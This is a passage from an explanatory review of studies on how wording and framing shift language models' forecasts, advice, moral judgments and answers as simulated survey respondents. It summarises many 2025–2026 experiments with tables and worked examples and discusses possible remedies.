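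Once the government has chosen a probability for the port closing, it can multiply that by the answer to the second question. If the model gives a 40% chance of a shortage after a closure, the chance of a closure followed by a shortage is 0.625 × 0.4, or 25%. The government should consider the cost of a shortage only after that, when it decides how much fuel to store.

### Which remedies improve the estimates

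Making a pair of answers consistent does not always make them more accurate. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) tested three small open models in simulations where each model repeatedly updated its estimate after seeing others' estimates. Averaging each inverted pair lowered the Brier score compared with the average score for the two original wordings. For a single forecast, averaging cannot make this score worse, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. Beating the better of the two wordings is harder, and by the end of the simulation the averaged estimate did so for only one of the three models.

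Paleka and colleagues earlier found that adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy a rule made them more consistent with that rule but did not reliably improve their accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues got better results with GPT-5.1. For each original question, they generated several related ones, including its opposite, and compared ways of combining the answers. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

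| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average ten separate runs of the original question | −6.6% |
| Make the smallest changes that satisfy all the rules | −2.8% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% |
| Train another model to reconcile them | −9.3% |

When asked to make its forecasts consistent, GPT-5.1 did so perfectly, but the forecasts became less accurate. The trained model did best, largely because it could read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement fell to 2.7%. Its advantage over averaging ten runs could be due to chance, so averaging separate runs is more practical for most users.

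Asking for several estimates in one reply is a poor substitute for separate runs, because the model writes each estimate after seeing the ones before it. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested prompts that asked for five estimates, with and without a weight for each. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. One was the gap between answers to matched wordings of the same question, so asking for weights made the models more sensitive to wording. Weighting the average, instead of counting all five estimates equally, changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. Breaking the problem into short arithmetic steps worked much better, but the test problems supplied all the numbers the model needed, which real forecasting questions rarely do.

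Warning a model about bias seems to help little, although the evidence comes from other tasks. Jhang cites Lou and Sun, who found that stronger GPT models still shifted their answers towards a number in the prompt after being told to ignore it. In Bini and colleagues' study of choices, giving models a summary of human errors to avoid made their answers to three questions about risk less rational.

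A warning that did work could also make a model ignore useful information. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) gave small open models news articles relevant to questions on the forecasting website Metaculus. The models tended to change their forecasts less than the website's human forecasters did.

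## Using a model as an advisor

Advising someone takes more than estimating how likely something is, because the right recommendation also depends on what the person wants. Questions often leave that out, so their wording can affect the answer more. In one large test, stating the same odds as a chance of failure instead of success changed about a third of models' recommendations, though it almost never turned a "yes" into a "no".

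### The same odds, worded as success or failure

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 240 high-stakes scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal rights. Each scenario had versions with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. The models saw one version at a time, recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rated the risk of the action from 1 to 5.

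In one scenario, a person is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. In the gain wording, there is a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome. In the loss wording, there is a 40% chance that it will not. Both versions end with the question "What should I do?"

Neither wording includes how much profit the person could make. If success doubled the $8,000 and failure lost it all, the investment would gain $1,600 on average (0.6 × 8,000 − 0.4 × 8,000). If success brought a profit of only $2,000, the investment would lose $2,000 on average (0.6 × 2,000 − 0.4 × 8,000). "Uncertain" is therefore an equally reasonable answer to both wordings.

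The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. Of these changes, 98.1% were to or from "uncertain". Reversals between "yes" and "no" occurred in 0.63% of comparisons, so a test that counted only reversals would have missed nearly all of these changes.

The most common change (1,301 cases) was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Another 681 answers went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of the changes, so when the wording changed an answer, loss wording nearly always made it more cautious. The person with the friend's startup might hear "it depends" or "don't do it" based on which of two equivalent numbers they quoted.

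| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct reversal | Rise in rated risk under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, raises the overall figure; the other six average 27%. Reasoning models seemed less sensitive to wording in some experiments on risky choices. But two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed their advice slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason before answering.

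Loss wording raised the rated risk most when success was unlikely. The average rise was 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success and 0.11 points at 80%. The size of the number in the question may explain the difference, since loss wording presents a 20% chance of success as an 80% chance of failing, and an 80% chance of success as only a 20% chance of failing. The researchers did not test this explanation.

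Random variation explains little of the effect. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and put each version to three of the models three times. Two answers to the same question disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to opposite wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time. The ranking of the models was less stable, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its advice more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in this test (32% against 14%) but less often on the full set.

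### Restating the probability

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, which replaces either wording with a standard sentence giving both probabilities. For the startup, the sentence would give a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. On the 32 conversational scenarios, this reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%.

The remedy works because it makes the two questions identical. The remaining 6.7% is about what random variation alone would produce. Rewriting the question removes the problem, but the model itself may be as sensitive to wording as before. When the researchers kept the original wording and told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing, the rate fell only to 22.8%.

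Rewriting also requires a number, and a user who says that a friend's businesses "usually work out" has not given one. Some decisions have more than two outcomes. If a treatment cures 60% of patients, some of the other 40% may stay the same and some may get worse, and the standard sentence would not show that difference. The sentence also always puts success first, which might affect the advice in a way this experiment could not detect.

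Consistent advice can still be wrong. A model that recommended investing to everyone would be consistent, but its advice would be wrong for anyone who needed the $8,000 for rent.

### Patients' questions about treatments

Patients often ask about a treatment in a way that suggests an answer. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Both questions in a pair came with the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model then classified each answer by whether it described the medical outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment.

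The models' answers to oppositely worded questions agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the same positive question. Most of the disagreement between opposite wordings would therefore have occurred even if the wording had stayed the same.

This effect of about 4 points is much smaller than the one in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. The studies used different models and measures, but the task may also matter. Yun and colleagues' models were given trial results and only had to report what the trials found, whereas models answering the startup question had to make a decision with little information.

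The effect was larger in conversations. The patient asked how effective (or ineffective) the treatment was, mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, asked the model to confirm that the treatment was safe (or dangerous), and thanked it for its advice. Agreement was 78.4% when both conversations were positive and 70.7% when one was negative, a gap of 7.7 points, compared with 3 points for single questions.

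These conversations differed in more than wording, since a friend's good or bad experience is weak evidence about a treatment. That experience still should not change how a model describes the trials' findings. The last message also attributed to the model a recommendation it might never have made.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers repeated only the positive questions. If negative questions produce more varied answers, answers to the two wordings would agree less often even if neither wording pushed them in a particular direction. Repeating the negative questions too would show whether their answers vary more.

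### Moral advice and doing nothing

Advice on a moral problem can depend on what will happen if the person does nothing. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 people in the United States on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against the greater good, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people. The researchers found the same bias in two further studies, one of which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

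Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media gives the example of someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also "no" when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help, so its advice would depend on how the person asked.

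Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without chatbot fine-tuning and concluded that the fine-tuning probably caused both biases. This supports the view that post-training can make models sensitive to wording, at least for moral questions. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions with opposite default outcomes. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the driver can stop it. A driver who chooses not to act in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second, so the two choices don't reflect a consistent view of what is best for the deer.

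| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

GPT-4o, which Cheung and colleagues had also tested, was the most consistent of the five, so newer models are not clearly better. All five would probably do better on ordinary questions, because Lee and colleagues picked dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when it played different moral philosophers. On a random sample from the full pool of dilemmas, the models answered "no" to both 7.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.6% on the chosen ones.

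The benchmark also cannot separate omission bias from a preference for the word "no", because "no" means doing nothing in both versions. Asking whether the driver will let the friend go ahead would make "yes" mean doing nothing. If a model still preferred doing nothing, omission bias would be the better explanation.

Lee and colleagues also tried several prompts on eight other models, most of them small or old. The table shows the average results.

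| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Reason, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

When models reasoned before answering, the share of "no" to both halved, but about half of that improvement came from models saying "yes" to both, which is just as inconsistent. Asking for a tentative answer first made the results worse, even though the model then had to consider the other side. Lee and colleagues suggest that models start with a cautious answer and then defend it. The prompt about principles lowered the share of "no" to both in six of the eight models but raised it from 49% to 90% in Llama 3.1 8B.

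### Advice after the outcome is known

Outcome bias, or judging a decision by its result, could also affect a model that keeps notes from one task to the next, if it writes down a rule based on bad luck. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 models and 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job, one clearly more reliable than the other.

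In one example, the better of two tools had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60%). The model read about a run in which the better tool had failed because of a temporary error, and wrote a lesson from it. The same model then started afresh with the full record, the result of that run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. One extra failure leaves the better tool's success rate at 84%, so the model should still choose it.

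Models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average when their notes contained the lesson after a failed run. The rate was 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, although the models still had information about the failure, and 0.2% when the same lesson followed a successful run. Neither the failure nor the lesson had much effect on its own.

Some of these choices might be defensible, because a recent failure can mean that a tool is still broken. According to the record in half of the tasks, failures were independent one-off events. The lesson raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by about 4 percentage points in those tasks and by 18 points in the rest. But in the example above, both tools were working that day, according to the prompt. Switching would make sense only if the better tool had more than a 28% chance of still being broken, which would bring its chance of success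 below 60%.

Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool after 39% of these failures and DeepSeek V4 Pro after 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Good luck had much less influence than bad luck. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note.

The instructions for writing the lesson may explain that difference. After a failure, they told the model to think about why the run had failed, which implies that something needed fixing. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after success and failure, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, reduced the rate to 3.1%. However, none of the failures in the experiment meant that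 a tool had broken, so these changes might also stop a model from learning when it should.

### Whether a model reduces people's own biases

A biased model could still help people if its advice is less biased than their own judgment. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company that studies decision-making, tested this in a randomised trial with 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). Some participants answered without help, some could consult a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some had to message it before answering. For a fourth group, the chatbot asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving advice.

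One scenario tested outcome bias. Participants imagined driving a taxi passenger to the airport by an industrial route, on which 11% of drivers arrived late, instead of the motorway, on which 15% did. Among participants who had no help, the share who would take the motorway next time was 32 percentage points higher if the passenger had missed the flight than if the journey had gone well. Among those who had to consult the chatbot, the difference was 10 points.

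The chatbot also reduced the influence of sunk costs, meaning money that people cannot get back. Participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting before a better room became available for free. Without the chatbot, the share who kept the hotel room was 29 percentage points higher if they had paid $300 than if they had paid $30. With the chatbot, the difference was 16 points.

On another question, using the chatbot made the bias worse. Participants chose between a $59 online magazine subscription and a $125 print and online subscription. Some also saw a decoy, a $125 print-only subscription. The decoy reduced the share choosing the cheaper online subscription by about 10 percentage points among participants without help and by about 30 among those using the chatbot. When BIT staff tried the chatbot, it could identify the decoy as a sales trick and still recommend the print and online subscription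 because that was better value than the decoy.

The chatbot seems to help when its advice ignores the irrelevant detail, and to do harm when its advice changes with that detail. Such sensitivity to wording may be a problem in medicine. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which models' clinical recommendations were often more biased than those of practising doctors.

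The participants probably followed the chatbot's advice without learning to avoid the bias. When BIT removed the chatbot and gave everyone new questions about sunk costs and decoys, the groups did not differ significantly. Encouraging reflection also did not significantly reduce sunk-cost or outcome bias, even while the chatbot was available.

A serious weakness of the trial is that only 70% of the people who had to use a chatbot finished it, compared with 94% of those without one. If the people who gave up were more prone to these biases, the remaining chatbot users would have looked less biased even if the chatbot had done nothing. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

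### When wording reveals what a person wants

A good human advisor listens to how people describe a problem. Someone who says that an investment has a 40% chance of failing may be more worried about losing money than someone who says it has a 60% chance of succeeding, so giving the first person more cautious advice may be sensible. Restating the probability in a standard form would then remove useful information about the person's concerns.

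Models respond to details about who would benefit from an action and how. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule could help someone. They then spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the suffering more vividly, or made the person in need a relative or friend. Each change typically made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

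In a survey of 132 people, the same changes had effects of about 8, 10 and 12 points. Most people would accept some of these shifts, since many think they owe more to their family than to strangers. But most models responded most strongly to the stated benefit, and people to the relationship. A model's answer may reflect what a user mentions but still give it a different weight than a human advisor would.

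But inferred preferences explain much of the other evidence poorly. A worried investor may need different advice, but the worry doesn't make the investment riskier, and loss wording still raised the models' risk ratings. The ratings also rose most at a 20% chance of success, when a person's attitude to risk should often matter least because the odds are already poor.

Models also respond to emphasis when judging legal cases, where the ruling should not depend on which values the person describing the case cares about. When Hwang and colleagues tested models on US Supreme Court cases, retelling the facts to emphasise values that favoured the side a model had rejected changed 40% to 49% of its decisions, while an ordinary paraphrase changed about 19% to 25%.

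Even when wording hints at a preference, the hint is usually weak. The investor may have mentioned a 40% chance of failure only because that was the number in the friend's business plan. A model can ask directly whether the investor could afford to lose the $8,000.

Researchers could use the same idea in an experiment to separate the two explanations. They could add a sentence to both wordings saying either that the person has other savings and would not mind losing the money, or that they need it for next year's rent. The recommendation should differ between those two people. If it still changed when the same person quoted the chance of failure instead of the chance of success, an inferred preference would be a much less likely explanation.

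## Using models as simulated survey respondents

A simulated respondent is a model prompted to answer a survey or experiment in place of a person. If people's answers shift when a question mentions a consequence, the simulated respondent's answers should shift in the same direction and by the same amount. A model used for forecasting or advice, by contrast, should usually ignore a change of wording that carries no information. A model that chose the same programme under both wordings of the disease problem would be a consistent advisor, but a researcher using it to predict people's choices would miss a framing gap of 50 points.

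Models often reproduce the direction of a well-known human effect, but they reproduce its size much less reliably. Their answers also tend to vary far less than people's.

### Average, spread and response

Suppose a town asks residents to rate how worried they are about a dam, from 0 to 10. Half answer 2 and half answer 8, so the average is 5. When the question mentions that a dam failure would flood a school, the average rises to 6.

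A simulated sample could match the average of 5 with every respondent answering 5, which would hide the division in the town. It could match both the average and the spread on the plain question, but give the same answers when the question mentions the school. Or its average could rise by the correct one point, but from 7 to 8 instead of from 5 to 6. Matching the average, the spread or the change therefore doesn't guarantee matching the other two.

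How simulated respondents need to match real people depends on the purpose of the survey. Someone choosing between two versions of a leaflet mainly needs the model to respond to the leaflets as people would. A council that wants to know how many residents are very worried needs simulated answers with the same average and spread as the residents' own.

### The chairman and the environment

Joshua Knobe's experiment on side effects is a useful test because the effect in humans is so large. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a new programme purely for profit. In one version, the vice-president says the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other he says it will help the environment. The chairman replies that this doesn't matter, and the programme has the predicted side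 effect.

Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, 42 people read a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill, and the corresponding figures were 77% and 30%.

Knobe suggests that blame may explain the asymmetry. Across both experiments, people rated the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise. Philosophers disagree about whether a side effect can ever be intentional, so it is unclear whether people are making a mistake. A simulated respondent should show the same asymmetry whether or not they are.

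The size of the human effect is less certain than its existence. The gap in the first experiment was 59 percentage points, but each version had only about 39 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41 to 77. Models with gaps of 45 and 75 points would both be consistent with Knobe's data.

### GPT-3.5's uniform answers

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the questions from 14 published studies, with about 1,000 runs for each. In six of the studies, at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a central question, so the planned analysis was impossible.

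One of the six was a framing question about driving to a distant shop for a discount. Both versions offered the same total saving, but one applied it to a cheap item and the other to an expensive one. In Many Labs 2, a replication project with thousands of participants, 49% of people said they would go when the discount was on the cheap item and 32% when it was on the expensive one. GPT-3.5 chose to go in every run of both versions.

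In their version of Knobe's experiment, Park and colleagues asked the model how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, on a seven-point scale. The model chose the highest level of blame for the harm in all runs and the highest level of praise for the help in 99.2%. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, it still chose the most blame in 94% of runs, but it now chose no praise in 96%. Reversing the options therefore turned almost no asymmetry between blame and praise into an extreme one. In Many Labs 2, only 49% of people chose the highest level of blame.

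Another of the 14 studies comes close to testing the severity effect. Participants imagined being a student in class and estimated how likely the teacher was to call on them. Being called on is worse for a student who hasn't prepared, and people in Many Labs 2 rated it slightly more likely when they imagined being unprepared, by 0.18 standard deviations. GPT-3.5 rated it less likely, by 2.49 standard deviations. That figure is large partly because the model's answers varied little, which makes a given difference larger when measured in standard deviations.

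Giving GPT-3.5 different identities did not make its answers more varied. In one follow-up, Park and colleagues assigned each run a random combination of characteristics such as age, race, religion and education. All 982 runs said it was wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people, while 17% of people in Many Labs 2 disagreed. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but newer models have also given less varied answers than people.

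### Where the asymmetry comes from

Post-training seems to matter a lot for Knobe's effect. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on 80 short stories, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentional each side effect was. The gap in the table is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

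| | Gap in base model | Gap after post-training | Harm, after post-training | Help, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 | 6.97 | 5.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 8.15 | 6.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 8.06 | 6.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 | 7.76 | 4.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 9.92 | 6.09 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 | 9.83 | 3.76 |
| People | – | 3.15 | 7.62 | 4.47 |

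All six post-trained models shifted in the same direction as people, but their gaps ranged from about half to almost twice the human gap. The smallest Gemma came closest to people on all three measures. The 9B version's gap was fairly close to the human gap, but it rated both harm and help about 2 points too high. The largest Gemma exaggerated the effect most, so a bigger model would have made this simulation worse.

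The human figures come from only 22 people, who rated 20 of the 80 stories, so small differences from them mean little.

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the asymmetry, but the base models may not have been answering the question. Their average ratings were all between 3.5 and 5.6, which might be expected if they produced plausible numbers that depended little on the story. Base models also had trouble answering in the required format in OptimismBench. Post-training may have taught the models to follow the question, revealing an asymmetry they had already learned from human text.

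The researchers also ran the same story through the base model and the post-trained one, and replaced the post-trained model's activity at one layer with the base model's. Layers are the successive stages of computation between the prompt and the answer. They then let the remaining layers produce the answer. At the most effective layer, the gap fell to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B.

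This doesn't show that the asymmetry is located in that one layer, because the swap, as described in the study, also discards the work of every earlier post-trained layer. The later layers receive only what the base model has computed. The swap lowered average scores on four general tests by no more than 1.5 percentage points, but Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness dropped from 56% to 46%. Removing the gap would also make simulations of people less realistic, because people have it.

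### Reproducing published experiments

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments, including Knobe's and the disease problem, and ran them on ten models. It scored separately whether a model showed the same effects as people and whether those effects were of a similar size.

The first score is the probability that the human data and the model's data support the same conclusion. If the human data make it 99% probable that an effect exists and the model's data make it 20% probable, the score is about 0.21. This is the chance that both have the effect (0.99 × 0.2) plus the chance that neither does (0.01 × 0.8). The second score compares the sizes of the effects. It reaches 1 only if the effects that are large in the model's data are also large in the human data, and on the same scale.

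Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on the existence of effects, at 0.53, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest on their size, at 0.27. Even a perfect repeat of the human studies would score only about 0.93 for size, because the original samples were limited. The models' main problem was reproducing the pattern of effects, as the correlation between human and model effect sizes never exceeded 0.31. A researcher therefore could not rely on these simulations to pick the most powerful of several messages.

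Knobe's effect was an exception. In a check with four models, the average score for its existence was 0.97, and it stayed above 0.91 when the researchers reworded the stories or removed the names. Recognising the experiment does not seem to have been necessary, since GPT-OSS-120B identified the source in only 5% of runs yet scored 0.997. But the same model showed almost no framing gap until a prompt named the experiment, so recognition may matter only for some effects. The score for existence also does not measure an effect's size. A model that called the harm intentional in every run and the help in none would score well, although its gap would be 100 points instead of 59.

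Other studies have found a closer match in effect size. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, cite work by Hewitt and colleagues on 70 nationally representative US studies. In that work, the effects GPT-4 predicted correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, though GPT-4 exaggerated them. The choice of experiments may explain some of the difference, since a third of the experiments in HumanStudy-Bench were strategic games such as bargaining, where models did worst. In a survey experiment about how accurate people think information is, Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found that models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently match their size in humans.

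Describing the respondents in more detail helped only a little. Adding age, gender and education raised the existence score for nine of the ten models, by 0.03 on average. Also adding a life story made no further difference on average. Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model lowered the score, though it might seem a good way to imitate a varied population.

### Setting the strength of a bias

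If a model's framing effect is too large or too small, a researcher can try to adjust it directly. Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) built a toolkit for this, *CoBRA*, after finding that character descriptions gave unpredictable results. They told four models to answer as an economist or a shopkeeper, expecting the economist to be less sensitive to framing. Only GPT-4o-mini behaved as expected, and DeepSeek-V3's economist was more sensitive than its shopkeeper.

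CoBRA measures a bias with questions that have five possible answers, scored from 4 (most biased) to 0 (least biased). If a model chooses them, in that order, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5%, its score is 2.95. The researcher picks a target score, and the toolkit adjusts the model until it reaches that score. The toolkit can do this by stating the desired strength of the bias as a percentage in the prompt, altering the model's internal activity or changing its weights.

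The toolkit calibrates a bias on one classic experiment, such as a choice about insurance, and checks it on another, such as the disease problem. This made different models behave more alike. Altering a model's internal activity controlled the bias more smoothly than stating a percentage, which produced jumps about twice as large between neighbouring settings.

But CoBRA's framing score is different from a framing gap. In its example question, one programme will save 200 of 600 people and the other will result in 400 deaths. These are the same outcome, so the question measures which description the model prefers when it sees both. A model with a human-like score on this question could still have a framing gap unlike that of humans when it sees only one wording at a time.

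Researchers have to know how strong the bias is in people before choosing a target. They can therefore use the toolkit to build a known human tendency into a simulation, but not to discover how people will respond to a new question. Giving every simulated respondent the same setting would leave out the differences between people, so a realistic sample would need a range of settings.

### How much the answers vary

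A November 2026 survey shows that AI models can give a narrow range of answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey that 1,321 AI researchers had answered.

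| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' median risk estimate was twice the researchers', but their mean was lower because some researchers gave very high figures. The models' answers would suggest that hardly any researchers put the risk at 50% or more, although at least one in twenty put it at 70% or more.

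The comparison slightly understates how much models vary, because Kauk averaged five runs of each model. Kauk's reliability figures imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for single answers, which is still only a quarter of the researchers' figure. The spread is also narrowing, from a standard deviation of 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, to 3.4 points among later ones.

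The models gave their own estimates rather than answering as AI researchers, so the survey is not a direct test of simulated respondents. But it shows that using hundreds of different models does not by itself reproduce the disagreement found among people. The models may have learned from the same published estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk used a single English wording, so the 10% figure might change with another. For the same reason, the survey cannot show whether models respond to a changed question as people do.

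Simulated answers that vary too little can also mislead researchers, even when the average shift is exactly right. Suppose mentioning a consequence raises the average estimate by 3 points in both people and models. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 23 points, a study would need about 940 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If the models' estimates have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, about 38 simulated respondents per version would be enough. A researcher who used the simulation to plan a human study would recruit only about 1/25 of the people needed.

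### When one changed detail changes others

A simulated experiment can also go wrong because the respondents do not exist before the prompt. In a human experiment, random assignment makes the groups reading each version of a question alike on average, and the wording cannot change anyone's income or home address. A model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out about a respondent, and it may fill in different details for different versions.

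Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o-mini to imagine being a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the usual amount. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for what the customer had paid last time and for the price of a competing product. The researchers had set the price at random, so it should not have changed what the customer paid in the past. Such links between prices would be reasonable in real shops, where a high price for one product often means that the shop is expensive.

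The model's buying decisions were unrealistic too. Among about 1,000 people, the share willing to buy fell steadily as the price rose, but the simulated share rose at first and then fell. Gui and Toubia argue that the prompt is ambiguous. It could be about what happens when someone sets the price at $6 or what is usually true when a shop charges $6, and the answers differ.

The same problem can create a false effect in a survey that mentions a consequence. Suppose the town asks whether residents support a tax to repair the dam, and half of the questionnaires add that the houses below the dam would flood if it failed. Suppose also that 80% of people who live below the dam and 40% of everyone else support the tax, and that the added sentence changes nobody's mind.

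A quarter of the real residents in each group live below the dam, so support is 50% in both (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40). But mentioning flooded houses may make a model more likely to simulate a respondent who lives below the dam. If 75% of the simulated respondents in that version live there, simulated support will be 70% (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40), and the simulation will show a 20-point effect that doesn't exist among real residents.

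Some of the model's assumptions are reasonable. People who read about the flood may also infer that the dam is in poor condition, and a good simulation should reproduce that inference. The model makes a mistake when it changes facts about the respondent that reading a sentence could not change.

Specifying those facts in the prompt helps up to a point. When Gui and Toubia added 14 demographic details and then a series of psychological traits, the errors fell at first but later grew. Mentioning a detail can also give it too much weight. When the prompt specified a competing product's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, while real shoppers are often less attentive. Stating where every simulated resident lives could similarly make flooding prominent before the question appears.

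Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model that the price was chosen at random and that the customer doesn't know this. This reduced the errors of every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the predicted share of people buying fell from 53 to 40 percentage points. That is still very poor, since always answering 50% would never be off by more than 50 points. Training the model on human answers about other products worked much better, reducing the error to 13 points, or 11 when the researchers also explained the experiment.

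The new instructions also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behaviour, so some of the improvement may have come from the new role. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that explaining the design may alter the psychological process the researcher wants to simulate.

### Checks against human data

Before recruiting anyone, a researcher can check whether a question's wording changes who the simulated respondents are. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) tests for this in political surveys by placing a leading statement before a question, then asking the simulated respondents about characteristics such as race and citizenship. In the dam survey, the researcher would ask where each respondent lives. If 25% say "below the dam" in one version and 75% in the other, the two groups are not comparable.

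Reversing the answer options is just as easy, and would have exposed the problem with GPT-3.5's praise for the chairman. The researcher should also choose the model, prompt and settings before seeing the human results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) notes that even small changes in a prompt's format can greatly affect the answers, so someone who tries enough versions may find one that matches the human results by chance.

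Researchers should compare simulated respondents with people on both versions of the question, and report the average for each version as well as the gap between them. The gap between Gemma 2 9B's average ratings was fairly human-like, but both averages were much too high, which the gap alone would not show. For questions with a scale, researchers should compare how many people and how many simulated respondents chose each answer. Testing whether the effect is statistically significant is not enough, because a greatly exaggerated effect would pass the test.

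The human sample must be large enough to show how big an effect the model should reproduce. With 500 people per version instead of about 39, the margin of error on Knobe's 59-point gap would shrink from 18 points to 5. Including a wording change that has no effect on people would also help, by showing whether it changes the model's answers.

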